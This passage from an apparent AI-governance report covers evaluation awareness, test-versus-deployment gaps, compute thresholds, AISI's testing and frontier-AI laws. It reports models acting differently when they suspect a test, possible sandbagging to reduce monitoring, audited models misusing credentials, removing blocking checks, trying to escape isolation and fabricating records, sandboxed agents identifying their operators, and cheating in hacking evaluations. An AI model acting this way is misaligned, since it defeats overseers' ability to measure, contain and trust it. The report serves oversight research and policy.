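Mythos 5.2 went outside far less often than Mythos 5.1. Better recognition of the trap probably doesn't explain most of this improvement, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 with nearly the same measured awareness as Mythos 5.1. However, the two columns come from different tests, and a model's awareness may vary between them.

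Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, is a more worrying case. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results from a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, run with and without an extra opening line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57 per cent without the line to 53 per cent with it.

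Fable 5.2 also took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's other traps. But it exploited accidental scoring flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark, and peralice thinks it cheats there about as much as Opus 5.5. If so, a tester who used only deliberate traps would have thought the model much more honest than it was. The evidence is thin, because peralice tried the extra line in only one environment, did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

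cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures how often awareness affects a choice but gives little idea of the direction or size of the effect. Without these, readers of a system card don't know whether to adjust its results up or down.

### Worse behaviour in the test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested at OpenAI whether six models respected warnings that they came across during long tasks. All six did worse in the test than in similar situations in real use. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect the opposite, that models will behave better when they recognise a test.

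Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on). A model that makes this mistake may treat a genuine warning as an attack and ignore it.

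Those figures are only correlations, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them they were being tested made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised success substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is good evidence that the models' interpretation of the test affected their behaviour. The size of the gap between test and real use is less certain, because the researchers could only roughly match the two situations.

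Telling models its objective would be the wrong way to fix the test. Scores would rise, but nobody tells a model in real use that someone is checking whether it respects warnings. The study also shows that a regulator can't account for awareness by subtracting a few points from every safety score. For these models, the regulator would have to add points, and a different number for each.

### Deliberate underperformance

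*Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, points out that a model's awareness that it is being tested can also undermine the tests of dangerous abilities that developers' safety frameworks rely on. A model could deliberately do badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and make its developer think it was still some way below a threshold.

According to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might underperform on tests because a person told it to or because it chose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, because the methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect.

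Sandbagging would be especially harmful to forecasts. If a model held back on hacking tests, its score would fall below the trend, and an authority might conclude that progress had slowed. The next model that didn't hold back would then appear to show a sudden jump in capability. However, Anthropic presents this as a risk to consider, and the 2026 scores on hacking and biology tests are so high that widespread sandbagging on them seems unlikely.

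The evidence that awareness affects tests of behaviour is firmer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it has already influenced their results, and that researchers can still study the problem directly in current models. This could become impossible if later models stopped mentioning their suspicions in their reasoning.

### More realistic tests and other methods

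Making a test harder won't stop models from recognising it as a test, and may make it easier to recognise if the extra difficulty looks contrived. Developers have therefore tried to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some scenarios from records of real work inside the company and gives them realistic infrastructure. Realism also has dangers, since some test environments in 2026 failed to contain the agents being tested.

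It may also be a temporary solution. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that awareness increases with each generation, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. More capable models are better at noticing made-up data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. A model can recognize even a simulation based on real conversations if a simulated tool contradicts something earlier in the conversation.

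This is some of the best evidence for the reset view, because it means testers may have to rebuild their environments for every generation even if the behaviour they are looking for hasn't changed. They can still keep some environments by measuring how often each new model recognises the current ones and replacing those it recognises most.

In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described three approaches that the company uses together, each with its own weaknesses. The first is fixed tests, which are useful for comparing models and noticing when a new one has got worse at something. The second is monitoring models during training and in use. The third is adversarial auditing, in which the company gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for failures.

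Watching real use avoids the problem of artificial environments, and Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows how it can reveal errors in a test. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use directly. But watching real use works best for common behaviour. If a model did something disastrous once in a million tasks, a developer who observed 100,000 tasks would have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Waiting for it to appear in real use would also defeat the purpose of testing before release.

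Auditing agents can search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. Because the auditors can keep changing their approach, a model can't rely on detecting a fixed set of scenarios. It might still detect the audit, and it may have failures that the audit misses.

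Comparing tests with real use and examining a model's internal states should stay useful for longer than any particular set of test scenarios, because neither method depends on one environment continuing to look real. However, both are harder for outsiders to use. A public authority can run a published benchmark on any model it has ordinary access to, but these methods require the developer's records or the model itself. The authority will usually get those only through an agreement or a law that requires the developer to allow audits.

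## Which regulatory knowledge carries over

Even an authority with a legal right to inspect a company's models and records has limited time to do so before the next generation arrives. It will use that time better if it knows which lessons will last. Regulatory knowledge comes in five kinds:

- what current models can do
- how fast their abilities are growing
- how to test models and bring out what they can do
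- how a model could lead to serious harm
- how AI companies behave and how authorities can supervise them

### How long each kind lasts

Knowledge of what models can do goes out of date fastest. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

Findings about what models can't do are especially likely to become outdated. In February 2026 no model had finished AISI's 32-step network attack, but by April one had. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive hacking abilities. A developer might have made that argument for some models of the time, but nobody could make it for GPT-6 Astra. Findings about what models can do tend to last longer, because new models rarely lose an ability. For example, a finding that models can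 write working exploits will probably still be true next year.

An estimate of how fast AI capabilities are growing seems to stay accurate for about a year, judging by forecasts from Epoch AI's index. But it can be badly wrong when developers find a new way to improve models.

Test methods usually stay useful longer than the scores they produce. In 2024 AISI was already using capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to find something hidden in a computer system. It was still using them in April 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview.

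Broad knowledge of how AI could cause harm has also lasted well. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed misuse, loss of control and harm to society among the risks. Those categories still cover most of authorities' concerns. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes a similar list in the EU's code of practice: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

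The details of each danger change sooner. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, suggests testing the danger from inexperienced attackers with prompts written by real novices. Such tests are sensible if the attacker has to guide the model through every stage, but they are much less informative about a model that can carry out the whole attack after a single instruction.

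An authority's knowledge of companies carries over in part. The main developers and their commercial incentives change slowly. AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, and the same two companies made the first models to complete its network attack test in 2026.

Company policies change faster. METR first compared them in August 2024, and by December 2025 its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered updated versions from some developers. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish a policy, but only twelve had done so.

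### A simple model of lost knowledge

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody can measure an authority's knowledge in units. Suppose that a fraction *d* of its knowledge becomes useless with every generation of models, and that it learns *L* new units in the same period. Then

knowledge next generation = (1 − *d*) × present knowledge + *L*

The total stops changing at *L*/*d*, where the authority forgets as much as it learns. The table shows the total for an authority that starts with nothing and learns 20 units per generation.

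| Share lost per generation (*d*) | Knowledge after five generations | Level at which it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never settles |
| 0.1 | 82 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

Under full carry-over (*d* = 0), the authority keeps everything it learns and its knowledge grows without limit. Under full reset (*d* = 1), it starts again every time and never knows more than it learned from one generation. A bigger budget also achieves more when *d* is low. An authority that doubled its learning to 40 units per generation would eventually gain another 200 units of knowledge if *d* were 0.1, but only 20 if *d* were 1.

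Shorter generations reduce *L* because the authority has less time to study each one. If it learns 40 units a year, it gains 20 from a six-month generation and 10 from a three-month one. With *d* at 0.1, its knowledge would settle at 100 instead of 200. But a shorter generation may also bring less change, and if *d* fell to 0.05, the total would stay at 200. Frequent releases are therefore a problem mainly when each new model still differs from the last as much as it did when releases were less frequent.

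An average value of *d* can be misleading, because the five kinds of knowledge go out of date at different rates. Suppose the authority divides its 20 units equally between test results, with *d* at 0.8, and test methods, with *d* at 0.1. It will end up with 12.5 units of results and 100 of methods, a total of 112.5. Using the average *d* of 0.45 would give a total of only 44. But the authority can't concentrate only on methods, since it needs current results to decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

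A rare but major change can do lasting damage even if most generations are alike. If an authority with 200 units lost half of them in one generation, it would have 120 after that generation's learning. With *d* back at 0.1, it would need another fourteen generations, or nearly five years at three generations a year, to reach 180.

The model leaves out at least two important effects. People who already know a lot learn faster, so *L* should depend partly on present knowledge. The model also treats outdated knowledge as merely useless, but an authority that doesn't realise its knowledge is outdated may act on it and do harm.

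### Training compute as a guide to ability

Regulators ran this risk with training compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why compute was a good guide to a model's abilities while larger pretraining runs drove most progress. Developers could roughly predict a model's performance from the inputs to its training. The biggest runs needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders could track. Only a few companies could afford these runs, so a regulator could focus on them and leave everyone else alone.

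Compute was convenient in other ways too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that it is measurable and that authorities can deny people access to it, since few companies make the chips. A developer can also report the planned size of a training run before there is a model to test. In its first year, AISI used the link between compute and ability to help choose which models to test, though it acknowledged that this could miss dangerous ones.

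Better algorithms gradually weakened the link between training compute and ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that developers need two to six times less compute each year to reach the same performance. A developer could therefore match an old model with a tenth of the compute after about three years and four months at the slower rate, or fifteen months at the faster one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that ability still rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but that better algorithms raise the line every year.

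Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023: replacing an older network design with the transformer, and better balancing model size and training data. Both save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If this is right, a compute figure stays informative about small models for longer than the average rate implies.

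Developers can also get around the proxy through distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. Fine-tuning takes even less, typically under 1 per cent of the computation used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An authority that counted only the computation for the final model would miss most of the computation that produced its abilities.

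Reasoning models caused a more fundamental problem, because their ability also depends on how much computation they use to answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in training + 0.7 × powers of ten in added inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference should perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain. Estimates from research on this trade-off range from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training run could be from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

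Ord points out that many methods stop helping long before a model has used 10,000 times the usual inference, although developers were quickly raising that limit. Extra thinking also helps far more with some tasks than with others. The same model might therefore perform like one trained with little compute when it answers a simple question and like one trained with a huge amount when it looks for software flaws, so no single figure for training compute can describe it in both cases.

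The relationship between pretraining compute and performance has held up better for some abilities than for others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well the best open-weight models perform at each level of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, it drew a line that 98 per cent of models should fall below, then checked the line against models from the following three months. On four of the benchmarks, the share below the line was within two percentage points of 98. In advanced mathematics, the line kept moving up.

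Post-training probably explains the difference. Models with only pretraining already scored close to the line on MMLU-Pro, a test that relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it in mathematics. Pretraining compute may therefore still be a fair guide to how much biology a model has learned, even if it doesn't reliably indicate how well the model can plan an attack. But the checks extended only a few months ahead and used open models, so they can't establish how long the relationship will last at the frontier.

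A fixed compute threshold also becomes worse at singling out the models that matter as training runs grow. No model on the market in 2023 had used 10²⁶ FLOP, but Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will have used more than that by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes that compute is still useful for initially selecting models, but that authorities must also watch how people use them. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting use and finds that fifteen could rely on technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a well-resourced state that ran the models itself.

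Caputo suggests that if too many companies reach the frontier for regulators to track each one, regulators should instead track the methods behind progress, because there will probably be fewer methods than companies. One such method is reasoning training, which soon spread from OpenAI to DeepSeek.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's testing methods have lasted better than its use of compute to help decide which models to test. The institute began testing models in November 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers, including recruits from Google DeepMind and Oxford. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that it had tested over 30 models by the end of 2025. Beaumont directs the institute, and most of the evidence about its progress comes from AISI.

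In October 2024 AISI was using four main methods: automated question sets, tasks for agents, attempts by experts to misuse a model, and studies of how much a model helps people. It arranged them in three tiers, starting with automated tests that took a few days. If these produced worrying or surprising results, staff spent one or two weeks on closer testing and, if necessary, several more weeks on the most thorough studies. None of this depends on a particular model, so AISI could use the same arrangement for each new one.

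AISI also kept its software. It published Inspect, its toolkit for running and scoring tests, in spring 2024 and was still using it for many evaluations in June 2026. Staff added tools for sandboxes, hacking tests and reading records of agents' actions. Their skills carried over as well. Red-teamers who had looked for ways around chatbots' safeguards could apply a similar approach to the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. One AISI team was attacking such systems by July 2026.

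The exercises were useful for less time. "The Last Ones" was useful for models released over more than a year and a half, but the harder Zero Energy stopped being useful the first time it was used. The staff could reuse what they had learned about building simulated networks, but the new exercise still took them months.

AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computation changed both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. Old results obtained under a low limit therefore can't be compared directly with new ones obtained under a higher limit, even on identical tasks. To keep a continuous record, testers have to retest some older models, which they can't do once a company has withdrawn them.

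Scores alone also became less trustworthy. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Without transcripts of a model's work, a tester might mistake a shortcut to the answer for hacking skill. AISI had been studying agents' transcripts since 2025, and in 2026 it released another tool to help evaluators check their interpretations of them.

Containment needed the biggest change. In April 2026 AISI described putting an agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. Later in the year, agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI tightened its security and acknowledged in October that more work remained.

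A sandbox may have held every earlier model only because none of them could escape. Other findings about what models can't do have the same weakness, so testers should check their containment again before each major advance.

In the simple model, AISI seems to have had a low *d* for software, general methods and staff skills, and a much higher *d* for test environments. In 2026 a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first guidance on good practice in testing, to which AISI contributed. A new institute can start from that guidance and AISI's published tools.

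But AISI doesn't write or enforce rules, so its record is better evidence about testing than about regulation. Companies also work with it voluntarily, and they might be less willing to share what they know with an authority that could fine them.

### The gap between companies and regulators

Companies usually know more about their models than any authority does, and they learn it sooner. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel argues that nearly all the expertise needed to regulate frontier AI is inside the companies that governments want to regulate. Regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private employers pay more. Regulators also have smaller research budgets, and intellectual property law protects much of the information they need.

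Early access to models is just as important as staff. Governments can arrange it by agreement, as the UK has with several developers, but the company then has a large say in which models testers see and for how long. If it gives an institute ten days before a release, the institute can complete AISI's first tier of tests and perhaps the second, but not a study that takes several weeks. Testers who get access only at release also miss what happens before it. METR needed Anthropic's unreleased models and internal data to conclude that the company's progress had sped up.

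Regulators can borrow expertise through secondments, in which staff move temporarily between companies and government. Singapore's public service does this in both directions, and Canada plans to bring 50 outside leaders into government from technology, finance, science and other fields. The evidence on whether such moves make regulators too friendly to industry is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire officials who were tougher than average, presumably because they have shown their competence. Others find that commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office.

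Secondments can leave an authority with less knowledge even if everyone behaves honestly. Suppose they raise its learning from 20 units per generation to 30, but *d* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 because the visitors take much of their knowledge with them when they leave. The authority's knowledge will then settle at 150 units instead of 200. It can avoid this by having visitors train permanent staff and write test procedures that others can use later, as von Knebel recommends.

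The greater danger is that regulators depend on companies for the facts. A company can overwhelm officials with technical detail or show them only the evidence that favours it. Von Knebel compares this with aviation, where Boeing obtained the right to certify parts of its own work and regulators failed to find critical faults in the 737 MAX. An authority that can't run its own tests may be in a similar position, because it can't tell whether a company's account is complete.

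von Knebel's remedies include competitive salaries for technical staff, money for independent assessments and published records of meetings with companies. He also suggests that officials wait at least two years before joining a company they have supervised. This would reduce conflicts of interest but might discourage the specialists whom regulators most need, since many will want to return to industry.

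The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* recommends hiring engineers to work alongside an agency's lawyers and other experts. Two employees of an AI company wrote the essay, which also recommends relaxing requirements that don't suit AI. The hiring advice is still sound, because a lawyer who understands the agency's duties and an engineer who understands the model can each notice problems the other would miss.

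### Learning from open-weight models

An authority can reduce its dependence by studying open-weight models. It can download a model without asking for access, test it without a time limit, examine its internal states and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. In October 2026 AISI published such a study of open protein models. Removing dangerous material from their training data was an effective safeguard, but further training could undo it.

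Open models also come close enough to the frontier to be useful for training staff. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers replace their models so often that this lag amounts to at least one generation.

What an authority learns from an open model loses a fraction *d* of its value when the authority applies it to a frontier model one generation ahead. If *d* were 0.1 for knowledge about test methods and 0.8 for results about what models can do, 20 units of each would be worth 18 and 4 units respectively. With a lag of two generations, they would be worth about 16 units and less than 1.

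Open models are therefore good for learning how to elicit abilities, detect evaluation awareness or build a secure sandbox, but a poor substitute for testing the latest closed model. Encouragingly, Zhang and colleagues found that the relationship between compute and scores often carried over from one group of open models to the next. But an authority couldn't have learned about reasoning training from open models until OpenAI's competitors had copied it.

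Running the models also costs money. Ord expects open-weight models that need a lot of inference to be much less useful to people who can't pay for it, and this applies to regulators too. An authority with only a few chips might download a capable model, test it with too little computation and underestimate what a richer user could do with it. Public computing facilities could help by letting several authorities share models and chips.

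An authority needs inspections, whistleblowers or reporting duties to learn how a company uses its newest model internally, how well it protects that model from theft and whether it reports its incidents. Even a perfect copy of last year's best model wouldn't reveal these things. But staff who have run and retrained a comparable model will ask better questions during an inspection and recognise incomplete answers more easily.

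## How rules can be written under each view

Staff can inspect a company only if the law gives them that right, and legislators have to decide whom a law will cover before anyone knows what future models will be able to do. Every way of writing such a rule therefore depends on a guess about capabilities:

- A fixed technical threshold assumes that one measurable quantity, such as training compute, will keep picking out the dangerous models.
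- A threshold that an agency can revise assumes that the agency will notice when it is wrong and change it in time.
- Duties attached to the company assume that the worst dangers will come from a few large developers.
- Recurring outside audits assume that an auditor's findings will stay true until the next audit.
- Safety margins with scheduled retesting assume that progress between tests will stay within the margin.

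### Fixed thresholds

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use the same training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of SB 315 applies to developers that train models above that threshold, and its main duties closely follow those in the other two laws. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act and most of SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

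The main advantage of basing rules on compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They learn a model's test results only after training, and its effects on society only after release. A law meant to influence how developers train their models has to use something they know beforehand.

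But a fixed compute threshold misses some capable models, because better algorithms and reasoning training have weakened the link between compute and ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, a California bill with a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that the governor vetoed in 2024. A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models as computation gets cheaper.

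Legislators can guard against either error, but doing so usually makes the other more likely. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares two versions of SB 1047. The May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, so training a model more efficiently wouldn't exempt it. The final version dropped this provision and exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train. If the price of computation fell by 30 per cent a year, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $49 million in 2026. A developer could then use about twice as much compute before the law applied.

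Even the compute used in training is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation that produced its synthetic training data, or the part of a failed run that it had to repeat. If a model keeps learning after release, it is also unclear whether everything it computes in use should count as training. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered by the law in one state but not in the other.

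### Thresholds that an agency can revise

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators provide a way to change both the value of a threshold and the quantity it measures. If authorities use training compute at all, the researchers would have them use it as an easy first filter to identify developers for closer review.

The EU's AI Act already allows much of this. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission can put other models in the same category, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. It must also amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the technology.

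The law firm Pinsent Masons says developers should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they have met it. Developers can contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk, but Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that they must show from the model's capabilities that it does not.

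The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the figure. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. That October, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposed regular reviews of the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at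 10²⁵.

This delay suggests that a power to revise the rules is not enough. A deadline for each review would make it harder to put off a decision, but a company planning a training run a year ahead would still be uncertain which duties will apply when the run ends.

American agencies face more legal obstacles. Bullock and colleagues explain that a federal agency must normally publish a proposed change, invite comments and respond to them, which takes several months to several years. White House review of an important rule typically adds several months. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold during a year-long revision.

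Courts may also reject the new definition. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to 3 horsepower, and manufacturers sued because they considered motors above 1 horsepower too powerful to be small. The court upheld the definition because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a court would now decide for itself which reading is better.

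Congress can reduce this risk by explicitly authorising an agency to define a frontier model. But permission to update a compute threshold might not let the agency replace compute with another measure. American export controls on supercomputers eventually needed that kind of change. They relied on the number of theoretical operations a computer could perform per second, and the Clinton administration raised the limit repeatedly in the 1990s as ordinary computers got faster. The measure later became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

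Reach or tests of dangerous abilities could replace compute as the basis for rules. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal from the Commission's research centre to count a model's users. That would suit harms that grow with use, but would be a poor measure of the risk from a model that one criminal group uses to attack a power grid. Bommasani and colleagues consider tests of dangerous abilities promising for safety rules, provided that authorities can agree on which tests to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. An authority could weaken this incentive by requiring every large developer to run the tests, whatever the results.

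Bullock and colleagues describe another option that fits the reset view unusually well. A law could treat a model as "frontier" until regulators understand what it can do and what risks it poses. Similarly, American chemicals law treats any substance missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list as new and requires a licence for it. Under the AI law, somebody would have to decide when regulators knew enough, and a developer could reasonably complain that its duties depended on how quickly officials worked.

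### Duties attached to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. In their sample text, the law applies to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. They expect the leading companies and their budgets to change much more slowly than the models and to be easier for legislators without technical training to follow.

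One argument for regulating AI companies, rather than only individual models, is based on a comparison with banking. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time. A bank's bad management can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI company could similarly let a rival state steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A rule about the properties of individual models would not address either risk.

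This approach also makes it less important to define what counts as a new model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the Illinois law as requiring a report before a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Developers and officials could disagree about which changes are substantial, and a model that learned continuously after release might change greatly without any single update clearly qualifying. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, a company could instead report at regular intervals on any important new abilities in all its systems, and also before any major decision between those reports.

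The state laws combine the two approaches. They use training compute to define frontier developers, but California reserves its heaviest duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Many of the duties concern the company as a whole. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, which should limit the cost of complying with all of them.

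A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat such groups as one business, and that an attempt by one of the few frontier developers would be easy to spot.

A more serious objection is that small companies can build dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and they warn against general measures of company size, such as the number of employees. Such measures could also cover a huge manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold avoids the problem with manufacturers because it counts only AI research, but it could still miss a developer that reached the frontier cheaply. Open models also tend to catch up with closed ones within months, so a danger that starts at a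 large company may soon spread beyond it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

A spending threshold also goes out of date, though perhaps more slowly. If a company's AI budget grew 2.8-fold a year, as the cost of frontier training runs has, the budget would rise from $200 million to $1 billion in about nineteen months. Legislators would have to decide whether the company had become more dangerous or had just paid higher prices to keep up.

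### Recurring outside audits

SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers in Illinois to pay for an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says no other state requires this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a step from disclosure to verification, since the other laws rely mainly on what developers report about themselves. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't replace a legal duty to undergo an audit.

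*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which auditors would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many contributors, so its support for examining the whole company isn't independent of theirs.

The paper proposes four levels of assurance to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier developers in general and the second for the most advanced companies in the near future. They say nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

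A yearly audit might be too slow for models whose time horizons grow eightfold in a year, so Brundage and colleagues would divide the work by how quickly things change. Auditors would study a company's management and safety culture periodically, review major changes such as a new model when they happened, and use software to monitor fast-changing systems continuously. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it held and would lapse automatically if they changed. For example, a finding that a sandbox was secure might lapse once the company used it to test a model with much better hacking skills.

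The reset view raises a deeper problem, because a new threshold may bring dangers that a company's safety framework doesn't cover. Under SB 315, auditors assess whether a company complies with its obligations, which include following its own framework. A company could therefore pass without addressing a new danger. Most companies' frameworks include few measures for finding unknown risks, so this could easily happen. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria as well, which would help if the auditors thought of the danger before the company did.

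Good auditors are also scarce, which could turn audits into a formality. A company that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, limits on moving between audit firms and AI companies, and a body to supervise the auditors, as the United States has for the auditors of listed companies. In 2025 California legislators proposed SB 813, which would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405, which would have created a state register of AI auditors.

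### Stating the assumptions behind a test

Findings can lapse at the right time only if someone has written down the assumptions they depend on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that the law should require developers to list these assumptions whenever they use evaluations to show that a model is safe. Outside experts would review the list, and regulators could halt development if the developer failed to justify the assumptions.

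Some of the assumptions concern the model being tested. The developer must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be ones that any dangerous model could do, or a dangerous model might fail them and look safe. The testers must also have brought out the model's full ability. In AISI's network attack exercise, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 got much further with a higher token limit. A developer that had to defend the lower limit in writing would have had trouble explaining why attackers would stop there.

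Other assumptions concern future models. Developers often look for precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. This works only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the gap between them is wide enough for testers to notice the precursor first. Suppose a developer tests its model each time training compute doubles. If the dangerous ability needs four times as much compute as the precursor, at least one test will fall between them, but if it needs only 1.2 times as much, both may appear between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet predict the size of this gap or be sure that there is one.

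They conclude that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, especially for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Taken literally, their proposal could therefore stop much of frontier development, which is its main drawback. It would also create legal uncertainty, because experts could reasonably disagree about whether a justification was adequate. A milder law could require developers to publish the list of assumptions and set a date for checking each one, without requiring them to stop over every unjustified assumption. That would give regulators useful information with much less disruption, but a developer could admit that an assumption was weak and release the model anyway.

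### How long a safety margin lasts

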